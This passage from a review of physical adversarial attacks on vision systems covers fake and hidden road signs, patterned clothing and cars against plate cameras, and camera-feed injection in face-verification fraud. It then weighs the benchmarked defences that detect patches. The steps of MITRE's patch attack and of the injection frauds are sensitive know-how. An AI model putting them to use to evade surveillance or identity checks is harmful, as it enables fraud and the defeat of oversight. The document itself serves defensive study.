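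The simulation dropped detections at random, independently in each frame. Real misses tend to come in runs, and a long run makes a tracker lose a sign, so the figure of zero may be somewhat too reassuring. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the result as a central reason for testing attacks on physical cars with the steering and brakes connected.

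Appearing attacks can also fail because of timing. Ma and colleagues tested four fake stop signs on a simulated self-driving car, ten times each. The car always stopped for their own design, which a detector could recognise from 30 metres away, and never for the three older ones. They attribute this to the older attacks working only at close range, when the car had too little time to react. SysAA counts a single false reading at any distance as a success, so it is a better measure of attacks on a dashboard display than of attacks on a car that has to brake.

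However, the rest of the system doesn't always protect the vehicle. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) tested OpenPilot, an open-source system that controls speed and keeps a car in its lane. The simulation included emergency braking, collision warnings and a model of the driver's reactions. Under attack, OpenPilot often failed to detect the vehicle in front at close range. It also braked dangerously late when there was no attack.

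A camera drone that follows a person typically maintains its distance by keeping the box its tracker draws around that person the same size. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the tracker draw a smaller box, so the drone flies closer as if the person were moving away. The attack always worked on a drone the researchers had built around models they knew. It also affected three consumer drones whose software they could not inspect, and in demonstrations it caused the drones to be captured or to crash.

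A pattern can also cause unwanted braking by distorting a vehicle's estimate of distance. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests on systems that estimate depth by comparing images from two cameras. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system calculated that part of the car was close enough to trigger braking. They used a real vehicle at the university's test facility, but the announcement doesn't identify it as a consumer product. Evenly spaced objects such as fence posts can cause the same error without an attacker.

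### How far a result on one car reaches

Spatial memorisation is part of the software around the recognition model, so only tests on finished products could have revealed it. Manufacturers appear to have built it for ordinary driving, unlike the consistency checks that researchers design as defences, but it can still thwart a hiding attack.

Testers see only a commercial vehicle's final output, so Wang and colleagues could not determine why one car's stop-sign function was much easier to fool than the others. They suggest that its manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or been slow to adopt newer models. They could rule out stored map data as the reason for the failed attacks, because they used a temporary sign on the roof of a car park, which no map lists. On a public road, a car that combines its camera with a map might still have a record of a sign that the camera missed.

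The cars are also anonymous. Wang and colleagues listed five models and tested four of them, but under an agreement with the manufacturers they do not say which results belong to which model. Ma and colleagues also hid the brands, and Morgulis and colleagues did not name their car. Other researchers therefore cannot repeat a test on the car that failed. Each of the recent studies used only two types of sign, and one of the two cars in the 2025 test of fake signs could not read stop signs.

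Finally, as with the commercial face recognition camera, each result comes from testing one version of the software. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness they found to the manufacturer, which may since have fixed it. An update could also create a weakness in one of the cars that resisted every attack.

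## Demonstrations, incidents and practitioners' views

Evidence from outside the research literature comes from security exercises, public demonstrations, criminal cases and people who work with recognition systems. The main public record is ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which separates exercises from real incidents. MITRE runs federally funded research centres in the United States. The catalogue's entry *Physical Countermeasures* includes adversarial patterns on stickers or T-shirts, disguises, decoys, and lights and laser pointers that interfere with a camera.

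### MITRE's own exercise

In 2020, MITRE's AI red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, used an adversarial patch to make a commercial face identification service report a wrong identity of the team's choosing. An early version of the catalogue, *Case Studies Page*, and a copy of the later record, PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, describe the main steps:

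1. The team gathered information about the service's model.
2. It got into the service through a valid account and found out which people the model could identify.
3. It built a substitute model from public data.
4. It optimised a patch on the substitute, averaging over simulated viewing conditions.
5. It sent input containing the patch through the service's programming interface, and the service returned the wrong identity.

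This was a transfer attack, and it shows that a skilled team could make one work on a finished commercial service. It is weak evidence of how often such attacks work, because the public account doesn't include a success rate, the number of participants, or a trial with an unoptimised patch. It also doesn't name the service.

The team also had access that a passer-by lacks, although an employee or a paying customer might have it. The team submitted the input through the programming interface, so it is unclear whether a camera outside its control ever filmed the patch.

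### A patterned car and a Flock camera

Flock Safety makes roadside cameras that photograph passing vehicles and read their number plates, and many US police forces use them. The cybersecurity researcher Bill Swearingen presented noRecognition, a project to hide people and vehicles from such systems, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. He and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and driven it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," he said, as quoted in TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

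Swearingen says he has run about 31 million tests and that his patterns can defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried. The tests were digital, according to Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). His software shows a candidate pattern to a detector, adjusts it if the detector still finds the object, and tries again. Most of the 31 million tests are therefore steps in a search, so their number reflects how much computation went into the patterns rather than how often a finished one works.

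The claim about 11 detectors may also rest on different patterns for different detectors. Swearingen told Fast Company that beating any single model was a solved problem for him, but that he was still looking for "that one pattern that works across many models at once". Someone who wears a pattern in public can wear only one at a time and doesn't know which detector the camera uses. TechSpot reports that the 11 include software used in systems associated with Flock, the body-camera maker Axon and the face recognition company Clearview AI. Results on an open-source component may not hold for the product, because the manufacturer may have retrained the component or added other checks.

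According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell*, the August claim about the Flock camera itself rested on a single test, and no video was available yet. Donut Media later released the video, and Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes a much more limited success.

| State of the car | Result |
|---|---|
| No wrap | Detected, with over 90% confidence |
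| Pattern on the body | Still detected, at some moments with no apparent effect |
| Pattern on the body and windows | Camera did not trigger |

According to Swearingen, the camera saves a photograph only when its confidence score for a vehicle is at least 75%. If so, the pattern only had to lower the score from a little over 90% to below 75%, but it did not reliably do so when applied only to the body. Carscoops attributes the failure to the camera's use of other cues, including the wheels and the car's heat.

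The result with covered windows could be due to hiding the windows rather than to the pattern. Windows are one of the most distinctive features of a car, and any opaque film would hide them. Carscoops describes no run with a plain wrap over the body and windows, which would separate the two effects. This control matters because random noise accounted for most of the apparent success against some detectors in the simulator tests of vehicle camouflage.

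Swearingen and his media partner ran the test themselves, so it was not independent, and Carscoops quotes no response from Flock. The demonstration is reasonable evidence that a heavily modified car can pass one camera unrecorded, but it does little to show that the method is practical, because the driver could not see out of the covered windows.

Other researchers would also find it hard to check the patterns, because Swearingen keeps the strongest ones off the internet so that camera operators cannot train their models on them. The public therefore has only his own account of how well those patterns work.

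### Clothing on sale

Swearingen launched a Kickstarter campaign the same week with a $5,000 goal, and it had raised more than $40,000 when Fast Company reported on it. The products include a T-shirt, a sweatshirt and a neck gaiter, in runs of 50, and each item carries a pattern generated for one buyer. Testing one garment would therefore be weak evidence of how well another works, unless the software's patterns are very consistent in strength.

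Other companies were already selling such clothes. The Leipzig brand Urban Privacy dates from 2017, according to Yaacov's *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (2026). Adversarial Apparel, in *Anti-Surveillance T-Shirts*, advertises patterns that "disrupt facial recognition, body mapping, and AI object detection".

Experts interviewed by the Guardian in July 2026 were more cautious, warning that the effect depends on the surveillance system and the conditions (Hill, 2026, *'Adversarial clothing'*). Vargas (2026), in *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don't expect an invisibility cloak*, concludes that the clothes work better as a privacy statement than as reliable protection. Nick Tidball, a co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, is the most optimistic person in the Guardian article. He thinks one celebrity could make the clothes mainstream, which is a prediction about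 fashion rather than effectiveness. Yaacov notes that Vollebak doesn't currently make clothing of this kind.

The trials on people and vehicles support the experts' caution, since many patterns worked poorly against newer detectors and from unfamiliar angles. A T-shirt has a further limitation against face recognition, because the recognition model receives only the cropped face. The shirt could still interfere with a person detector or give the system a false face to process, but unlike a neck tube or an ordinary scarf pulled up over the nose, it cannot directly change how the wearer's own face looks.

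Some shirts are designed for an appearing attack instead. They carry shapes that resemble number plates, which are meant to fill plate readers' records with false entries. DeFlock The USA's *Can a Shirt Really Confuse a Flock Camera?* (2026) calls this "not a proven countermeasure" and points out that many systems also check for the shape, speed and position of a vehicle. DeFlock The USA campaigns against Flock's cameras and would presumably welcome a shirt that defeated them, which makes its scepticism somewhat more credible.

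### The tax fraud and hijacked cameras

In the best-known crime in this area, two people in China posed as other people to pass the face recognition check on a government tax system in Shanghai. Starting in 2018, they created a shell company, used the system to send invoices to supposed clients, and fraudulently collected $77 million, according to an entry in an AI vulnerability database, AVID (2023).

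*Case Studies Page* describes how the attackers bought personal details and photographs of their victims and used software to turn the photographs into videos in which the faces blinked. They then used a modified phone that sent the video to the face recognition system in place of a live picture from the camera.

MITRE (2023) describes the case as "an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system", and AVID files it under adversarial examples, but neither label fits in the narrower sense used for patches and clothing. The attackers did not wear or show anything to fool the camera, and they did not optimise a pattern. The face in the video was the victim's, so the recognition model matched it correctly. The check for a live person in front of the camera failed because the system accepted the phone's picture as genuine.

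This was an injection attack, so the attackers avoided the loss of image quality from printing and filming, and they didn't need to know anything about the recognition model. A monitor that looks for strange textures would find none, so detecting a false feed requires other methods.

A more recent case in the catalogue, contributed by the biometrics company iProov, uses the same idea with newer tools. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes how iProov's red team attacked the remote identity checks that banks and other firms use for new customers. The team swapped a victim's face onto live video and fed the result to the app in place of the camera's picture. In a test environment, the altered video passed the liveness check, and the team completed the verification under a false identity.

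Unlike the tax fraud, the iProov case was an exercise. The record, as copied in PromptRiskDB's *Live Deepfake Image Injection to Evade Mobile KYC Verification*, ends with the statement that the researchers "could then have caused financial harm to the victim". iProov argues that buyers of identity checks should explicitly test them against injection, according to Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC*. The company has a commercial interest in that advice, but the tax fraud shows that the threat is real.

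### A survey of practitioners

People who build and run face recognition systems might know of attacks that never reach a public catalogue. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) surveyed industry professionals, half of whom said that customers had reported adversarial attacks. Respondents also tended to consider visible attacks that anyone can carry out more dangerous than inconspicuous ones that take expertise.

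The first finding comes from too weak a sample to be striking. The text gives the number of respondents as 40, but the table of their backgrounds adds up to 50. The researchers recruited them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, where people's claims about their jobs are hard to verify. Even in a random sample of 40 real professionals, a result of half would be compatible with a true share of about 35% to 65%.

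The answers also can't establish how many attacks took place or what they involved. Several respondents could have meant the same incident, and a customer who reports an attack may have seen only somebody holding up a printed photograph. The survey therefore gives reason to suspect that public records are incomplete, but it doesn't confirm that anyone has used an optimised pattern against a working system.

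The same researchers designed the AdvColor attack to show how simple a threat can be. The attacker holds up a printed photograph of a face under coloured light, and a search optimises the light instead of the print. The attack worked well in the laboratory but succeeded in only 10.6% and 3.2% of attempts on two commercial products. Those rates would still matter at an unattended door that allows unlimited attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 3.2% success rate would have about an even chance of getting in within 21 attempts (1 − 0.968²¹ ≈ 0.49).

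The tax fraud also fits the respondents' view that easy attacks are more dangerous, because the criminals bought photographs and phones and did not need to optimise anything.

### Why no confirmed crime has used a worn pattern

None of the cases above is a crime in which somebody used an optimised physical pattern.

| Case | What the system received | Optimised physical pattern? | Crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
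| MITRE's exercise, 2020 | Input containing a patch | yes | no |
| Flock demonstration, 2026 | A view of a patterned car | yes | no |
| Tax fraud, from 2018 | Substituted video | no | yes |
| iProov's exercise, 2025 | Substituted video | no | no |

The catalogue's labels are consistent with this. PromptRiskDB, which copies them, lists physical countermeasures as "demonstrated" and gives MITRE's exercise as an example. It classes the camera hijack as an incident and labels the technique that case illustrates, buying consumer hardware for an attack, as "realized".

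The absence of reports could mean that such crimes are rare or that nobody notices them. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose that for each attack there is a probability q that somebody notices it, works out the method and makes it public. If the attacks are independent, the probability of hearing about none of N attacks is

(1 − q)^N

If each attack has a 10% chance of being publicly reported, the chance of seeing no reports falls below 5% after 29 attacks, so a lack of reports would be good evidence that there have been fewer than about 30. If the chance of a report is 1%, it takes 299 attacks, and if it is 0.1%, almost 3,000. Nobody has measured this chance for any kind of physical attack.

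Impersonation attacks are probably much more likely to be discovered than hiding attacks. Fraud victims lose money and so have a reason to investigate. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals seldom use optimised patterns for impersonation. They also have little reason to, since hijacking a camera feed is more dependable.

When a hiding attack succeeds, no victim knows that the system failed. If Swearingen is right about the 75% threshold, a Flock camera that misses a car doesn't keep a photograph that somebody could check later. Cameras that record continuously keep the footage, but an investigator who sees someone in a brightly patterned shirt has little reason to ask whether the software detected that person. A failed face match looks like an ordinary error. *Case Studies Page* states that machine-learning systems in use have "little to no logging and alerting",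 although that remark is several years old and covers all kinds of systems.

The better argument that hiding attacks are rare is that simpler alternatives exist, not that reports are lacking. Someone who wants to avoid identification can wear a hood and a medical mask, which cost little, attract less attention than a garish pattern and work regardless of which model the camera uses. Drivers also have simpler options. The musician and video-maker Benn Jordan has shown a clear sticker that leaves a number plate readable to people but confuses the software, according to Carscoops. In November 2026, Charles reported on a device that hides the plate altogether (*YouTuber Invents Device That Makes License Plates Disappear When Passing Flock Cameras*).

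### Privacy and policing

Swearingen says he wants to let people "opt out of being tracked". He told reporters he had felt uneasy about attending a protest because cameras might track the participants. The case for such clothing is strongest where people have had no say in the surveillance. DeFlock The USA argues that most American communities acquired plate readers with little public debate, and that the cameras record every passing driver whether or not police suspect them of anything. Tsui (2026) reports in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* that police officers have also misused the technology, in some cases for stalking.

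Face recognition systems can also misidentify people. Hill cites evidence that this happens more often to Black and Asian people than to white people, and reports that Britain's biometrics watchdogs have called for more laws and a regulator. Yaacov cites a poll in which about 60% of respondents saw the technology as another step towards turning Britain into a surveillance society.

The policing objection is that patterns which hide protesters also hide people driving away from robberies. Police use recognition systems to find vehicles and people of interest, and crowd-monitoring systems can also search for missing people. Charles considers the plate-hiding device legally questionable because number plates exist so that others can identify a car. That argument is weaker against a patterned shirt, because people have no general duty to be recognisable to software.

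Both arguments assume that the patterns work, but so far there is little evidence that they do. A failed pattern may also leave its user worse off. According to Carscoops, Flock says its system can identify vehicles by colour, decals and other visible details. A patterned car that the camera detects should therefore be easier to find again than a plain one. A protester who attends a march only because they trust a shirt could also be worse off if it fails. DeFlock The USA recommends that people request public records and speak at council meetings instead, and any limits on the cameras won this way would also protect people who wear ordinary clothes.

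## Finding an attack pattern in a single image

A single-image monitor checks each frame for a region that differs from ordinary scenery in a way typical of optimised patterns. It needs no second camera and no earlier frames. Most designs leave the detector unchanged, so an operator can add a monitor to a system already in use.

### Raising an alarm or erasing the region

A monitor that finds a suspicious region can raise an alarm, or it can erase the region and run the detector on the repaired image. An alarm alone doesn't help the detector find a person the patch is hiding. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) criticises DetectorGuard, which only raises alerts, because the system loses its function during an attack. Erasing keeps the system working, and *Saliuitl* (2025) calls it the most promising approach for autonomous machines. But a mistaken erasure is harder to notice than a mistaken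 alarm, because it can remove a real person from the image and leave no trace in the output.

An erasing defence can also serve as an alarm. In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) converted several older defences into alarms that go off whenever the model gives different results on the original and repaired images. Such an alarm misses patches that fail to fool the model.

### Sharp edges and varied pixels

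Speckled noise changes from pixel to pixel far more than skin, sky or asphalt does. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing* (LGS), detect it by measuring the pixel gradient, the rate at which brightness x changes across (a) and down (b) the image:

g = √( (∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)² )

This gradient is a property of the picture, unlike the gradient an attacker follows when optimising a pattern. The software scales g to run from 0 to 1, divides the image into overlapping windows of 15 by 15 pixels, and keeps only the windows in which g averages more than 0.1. It then changes each pixel in those windows to

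x · (1 − λg)

where λ sets the strength and the software caps λg at 1. With λ = 2.3, a pixel with a brightness of 0.8 and a gradient of 0.3 darkens to 0.25, while one with the same brightness and a gradient of 0.02 only darkens to 0.76.

Naseer and colleagues tested LGS on an image classifier with 50,000 photographs. A patch covering 2% of the image lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, and LGS raised it to 70.9%. On clean photographs, LGS lowered accuracy to 71.1%. A weaker setting (λ = 1.5) reduced this loss from 4.6 to 2.9 percentage points, but with a patch covering 4% of the image, accuracy was 55.7% instead of 69.4%.

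Later patches are usually smoother than the noise in this test, because attackers add the total-variation penalty. Zheng and colleagues say that darkening the sharpest pixels is no longer enough to remove such patches. Their benchmark of patch defences used LGS only to find the patch, then blacked out the whole region.

Jedi, by Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), looks for variety instead of sharpness. It measures the entropy of each small block of pixels,

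H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in the block that have the value i. The table works this out for two blocks of 16 pixels.

| Block | Brightness values | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 200 (12 pixels), 201 (4 pixels) | −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 | 0.81 bits |
| Part of a patch | eight different values, 2 pixels each | −8 × 0.125 log₂ 0.125 | 3 bits |

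A threshold of 2 bits would flag the patch but not the sky. It might also flag leaves or gravel, which contain many shades too. Entropy doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged, so a chessboard of black and white pixels has the same entropy (1 bit) as a block whose left half is black and right half is white.

According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), Jedi slides a window over the image to build a map of entropy. It sets its threshold for high entropy partly from the image and partly from statistics of clean images. An autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct images from a compressed form, then completes the high-entropy fragments into the shape of a whole patch. Jedi fills that region with a blend of the surrounding pixels.

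Tarchoun and colleagues report that Jedi detects 90% of patches on average and undoes up to 94% of successful attacks. Jing and colleagues got much worse results on Faster R-CNN, where Jedi covered at least half of the patch in 9% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of patch. They found the default settings less effective and adjusted them for some patches, so the difference may largely reflect how sensitive Jedi is to its thresholds.

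### Networks trained to recognise patches

A defender can also train a network on images that contain patches, instead of choosing a property to measure. *Segment and Complete* (2021), or SAC, uses a segmentation network to decide whether each pixel belongs to a patch. NAPGuard retrains a YOLOv5 detector to draw boxes around only patches. Its training emphasises the fine detail typical of optimised patterns, and in use it first filters out coarser features of the scene. Adyolo adds a "patch" class to a YOLO detector.

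These networks may learn to find only the kinds of patch in their training data. SAC's developers trained it on noise-like patches. In tests by Jing and colleagues, it located every noise-like patch, 34% to 38% of patches designed for printing, and at most 1.3% of patches for five of the six natural-looking designs.

### Comparison with clean images

NutNet doesn't need example patches because it learns what clean images look like. It splits the image into blocks and passes each one through an autoencoder. The autoencoder is trained to be bad at reconstructing anything unlike its clean training images, so a large difference between a block and its reconstruction suggests a patch. NutNet fills the suspicious blocks with grey. The autoencoder can also reconstruct harmless scenery badly, and Zheng and colleagues found that NutNet tends to mistake background for patches.

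DIFFender uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to locate the patch and paint a plausible replacement. A separate text prompt guides each step.

### Shared information and traces of compression

PAD, the defence designed by Jing and colleagues, starts from the idea that a patch has little to do with its surroundings. Part of a brick wall gives a good idea of what the neighbouring part looks like, but not of a poster hanging on it. Mutual information measures how much two neighbouring blocks, A and B, reveal about each other:

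I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

where H(A, B) is the entropy of the pairs formed by pixels in matching positions. PAD slides a window over the image and averages its mutual information with the windows above, below, left and right.

By this reasoning, a patch should have low mutual information with its surroundings. But the published method uses the average directly as a "heat" value and keeps the hottest areas, so it selects the windows that share the most information with their neighbours. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, also measured unusually high mutual information in patches.

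The entropy example suggests an explanation. Two neighbouring patch blocks, each with an entropy of 3 bits, form only 16 pairs of pixels, so their joint entropy H(A, B) is at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Their mutual information is therefore at least 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 bits, even if the blocks are unrelated. Two blocks of sky can share at most 0.81 bits, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either block. In small windows, high mutual information may partly reflect high entropy, so the method may work for a different reason from the one its designers give.

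PAD also looks for traces of compression, because a patch pasted into a photograph often has a different compression history from the rest of the image. PAD saves the image again as a JPEG at several quality settings and maps how much each pixel changes, since areas with different histories change by different amounts. It adds this map to its other one, keeps the fifth of the image with the highest values, and uses a general-purpose segmentation model to find the outlines of objects. It then blacks out any object that lies at least half inside the area it kept.

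The compression traces worked better than mutual information in most of the digital tests. They are weaker when a camera photographs a printed patch, because the patch and the scene then go through the same lens and compression. Jing and colleagues report that mutual information is more useful in that case. PAD still lowered the success rate of printed patches in APRICOT, a public collection, to 2.27%. On clean images, its effect on average precision (AP) ranged from a loss of 0.34 points to a gain of 0.45 across three detectors.

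### Strong responses inside the detector

An adversarial patch has to affect the detector strongly to work, so it may leave a trace in the network's internal responses. SpaNN looks for this trace in the first convolutional layer, which responds to simple features such as edges. At each of 20 thresholds, from 0% to 95% of the strongest response, it keeps the points above the threshold and groups neighbouring ones into clusters. A small network then detects whether the image contains a patch from four curves, which show how the number of points, the number of clusters and two measures of their spread change with the threshold.

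Earlier methods used a single threshold, and the best value depended on the model and the type of image. Themis, for example, looks for one dense area of strong responses, covers it, and raises an alarm if the model's output changes. The table shows the percentage of images that SpaNN and alarms based on three other defences correctly classified as attacked or clean, counting only patches that fooled the model. With equal numbers of attacked and clean images, guessing would score 50%.

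| Task | Patches per object or image | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting people (INRIA) | 1 | 90.2 | 87.9 | 68.9 | 65.9 |
| Detecting people (INRIA) | 2 | 95.1 | 92.6 | 62.3 | 70.5 |
| Detecting various objects (Pascal VOC) | 1 | 86.1 | 80.5 | 65.2 | 56.7 |
| Detecting various objects (Pascal VOC) | 2 | 91.2 | 83.5 | 62.3 | 65.1 |
| Classifying images (ImageNet) | 1 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 89.1 | 69.8 |
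| Classifying images (ImageNet) | 2 | 96.6 | 63.9 | 83.0 | 75.8 |
| Classifying images (ImageNet) | 4 | 97.3 | 57.8 | 80.0 | 88.7 |

SpaNN handles images with several patches well, although its training images had only one patch each. Its lead over Themis on the INRIA person-detection test is weak evidence that it is better. The single-patch attack worked on only 66 of the 288 test images, so after adding an equal number of clean images, the lead amounts to three images out of 132. The lead on Pascal VOC is more reliable because it is based on about 1,400 successful attacks.

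Byrd Victorica and colleagues show SpaNN's false alarm rate only as curves and describe it as very low. If the rate is that low, most of SpaNN's errors are missed attacks. If it raised no false alarms, its accuracy of 86.1% would mean it missed 28% of the successful single patches on Pascal VOC.

SpaNN can also detect patches that fail to fool the detector. On INRIA images with a single such patch, it was right 92.1% of the time, while Jedi was right 50.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. This warns an operator early that somebody is trying out patterns. SpaNN's main limitation is that a defender has to retrain it for each setting, such as a new detector.

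*Jujutsu* (2021), a defence for image classifiers, also looks for areas with an outsized influence on the result. It reports a false positive rate of 0.67%, or about 600 false alarms an hour at 25 frames a second.

### Nine defences on the same images

Developers usually report that their own defence beats older ones, but they test on different patches and detectors. Zheng and colleagues put 11 defences through the same tests in a benchmark presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, most for hiding attacks and a few for appearing attacks. They pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs, for a total of 94,000 images. The attacker knew the detector's internals but had not designed the patches to beat the defences, so the defences faced an easier test than an adaptive attack.

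The table covers hiding attacks and leaves out two certified defences, which the researchers tested separately. Without a defence, the mean AP for people was 30.74 on attacked images and 92.70 on clean ones. The lowest AP is for the worst combination of detector and attack. Zmask, also in the table, checks both early and late layers of the detector for unusually strong responses.

| Defence | Main method | Mean AP, attacked | Lowest AP, attacked | Mean AP, clean | Time per image |
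|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | reconstruction | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 | 71 ms |
| PAD | mutual information, compression | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | trained patch detector | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 | 459 ms |
| LGS | pixel gradients | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 | 832 ms |
| Adyolo | trained patch detector | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 | 62 ms |
| SAC | trained segmentation | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 | 44 ms |
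| Jedi | entropy | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | internal responses | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 | 417 ms |
| DIFFender | diffusion model | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 | 12.2 s |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard each recovered about three quarters of the AP that the patches had removed, and SAC recovered about half. The mean APs of the top three differ by at most 0.6 points, which is too little to rank them. Better reasons to rank NutNet first are its speed and its worst result, which is well above that of any other defence.

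A camera that delivers 25 frames a second leaves 40 milliseconds to check each one. None of the nine defences is quite that fast on the researchers' hardware, although SAC comes close and NutNet could check about every second frame. PAD takes 30 seconds to process one image, and the camera delivers another 750 in that time.

A defence's losses on clean images matter because patches are rare. NutNet gains 45.8 points on attacked images and loses 3.3 on clean ones. By a rough calculation, it raises the average score only if more than about 7% of images contain a patch (3.3 ÷ 49.1). For NAPGuard, which loses 0.02 points on clean images, the threshold is below 0.1%. An operator may still accept NutNet's loss if missing one attacker is much worse than missing many ordinary passers-by.

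A defence can also make a detector less accurate under attack. YOLOv7 resisted the patches better than any other detector in the benchmark, scoring a mean AP of 65.14 with no defence. NutNet lowered this to 63.66 and DIFFender to 56.53. NutNet also lowered YOLOv7's AP on clean images from 95.58 to 87.20. Adding a monitor to a fairly robust detector may therefore make it worse, so an operator would need to test the two together.

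Some of the defences also work against appearing attacks. Zheng and colleagues took scenes with nobody in them and pasted in a patch that detectors classify as a person. Without a defence, the detectors' AP for these false people reached 35.43, where lower is better. PAD and NutNet reduced it to zero on all six detectors tested, and NAPGuard reduced it to about 1 or less. The test used only one attack method, with a patch computed on YOLOv2.

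None of the results show how the defences treat harmless printed patterns. Zheng and colleagues report no test with unoptimised posters or patterned shirts pasted over people. Such a test would show whether a monitor responds specifically to attacks or to anything that looks out of place.

### Why accurate location isn't enough

Some developers judge a defence by how precisely it outlines the patch. Zheng and colleagues found that this precision poorly predicts whether the detector then finds the person. The table gives their results for patches made by the method of Thys and colleagues, against which the detector had an AP of 33.9 without a defence. Overlap is the intersection over union (IoU) of the erased area and the true patch, with pixels pooled over all images.

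| Defence | Overlap with the patch | AP after the defence |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 65.2% | 74.4 |
| NutNet | 20.8% | 72.3 |
| PAD | 21.4% | 68.4 |
| Adyolo | 17.9% | 57.3 |
| SAC | 20.9% | 52.4 |
| DIFFender | 8.3% | 51.6 |

NutNet and SAC have almost the same IoU, but their APs differ by 20 points. This is possible because a defence that erases too much can have the same IoU as one that erases too little. Suppose a patch covers 100 pixels. One defence erases all of it along with 300 pixels of background, for an IoU of 100/400, or 25%. Another erases 25 pixels of the patch and nothing else, so its IoU is also 25%, but three quarters of the patch is still in place. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar contrast between PAD, which often erases too much background, and SAC, which produces smaller masks.

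Erasing too much is harmless only if the extra area is background. Even perfect erasure leaves a blank shape over the person. Plain grey patches lowered AP considerably in tests by Wu and colleagues, so no erasing defence is likely to restore the full clean AP. This may be why the defences in the benchmark located larger patches more accurately than smaller ones but restored less AP by erasing them. The choice of fill for the erased area made little difference overall, though black did somewhat better than grey, and painting in a plausible background had mixed results.

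### Natural-looking patches

Two of the benchmark's attacks use a generative model to make patches that look like dogs. The defences improved AP much less against these patches than against garish patterns.

| Patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | NutNet | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA (garish) | 36.6 | 48.8 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 73.6 |
| Method of Thys and colleagues (garish) | 33.9 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 68.4 |
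| GNAP (dog) | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| DM-NAP (dog) | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 81.3 | 84.6 |

The dog patches are also much weaker attacks, so the defences have fewer lost detections to recover. With NutNet or PAD in place, the detectors found people with dog patches more reliably than people with either garish patch. This supports the argument by Wei and colleagues that an attacker has to give up some effectiveness to gain stealth. But the weakness of the dog patches can't explain why SAC achieved almost nothing, since it located practically none of them.

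Zheng and colleagues propose that natural-looking dog patches escape detection because they come from a different data distribution, meaning that as a group they look unlike the patches that defences learn from. Earlier researchers thought natural-looking patches escape because their fine detail resembles that of their surroundings, but Zheng and colleagues measured the detail in natural-looking and other adversarial patches and found little difference.

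They measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features a standard network extracts from two sets of images and is 0 for identical sets. Among patches optimised on Faster R-CNN, the three garish types were 57 to 75 apart, while the dog patches were 149 to 173 from the garish ones.

TC-EGA, the repeating texture by Hu and colleagues, is an exception to the pattern that supports the explanation. It is garish, but the version computed on YOLOv2 was 142 to 163 away from the other garish types. NAPGuard was also less effective against that version, with an AP of 47.5, compared with 72.9 against T-SEA on the same detector. A garish patch can therefore escape too if it is unlike the patches used for training.

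Zheng and colleagues got more direct evidence by retraining three defences on most of their patch types and testing them on two clothing patches left out of the training.

| Defence | Cloak patch, before | Cloak patch, after | T-shirt patch, before | T-shirt patch, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.2 | 71.3 | 34.3 | 64.5 |
| Adyolo | 18.3 | 22.4 | 8.2 | 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 52.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 | 70.9 |

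Training on the new training set greatly improved SAC and NAPGuard on patches that were not in their training data. The new set was larger and more varied, so the comparison doesn't show how much size and variety each contributed. More data does not always help, since retraining NAPGuard on APRICOT lowered its AP on the cloak patch from 52.2 to 43.9.

This dependence on patch type also explains why NAPGuard nearly leads the benchmark but did poorly in the comparison with SpaNN. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested person detection with a DM-NAP patch, the type against which NAPGuard helped least in the benchmark.

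### Printed patches in front of a phone camera

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them with an iPhone 16 Pro, which gave 540 frames. They varied the distance (3, 6 and 9 metres), the light (five levels) and the angle (up to 90 degrees to either side).

- **Distance:** The patches weakened as they moved away, and AP rose from about 60 to 85. People are normally harder to detect from farther away, so the fading of the pattern must have outweighed that effect.
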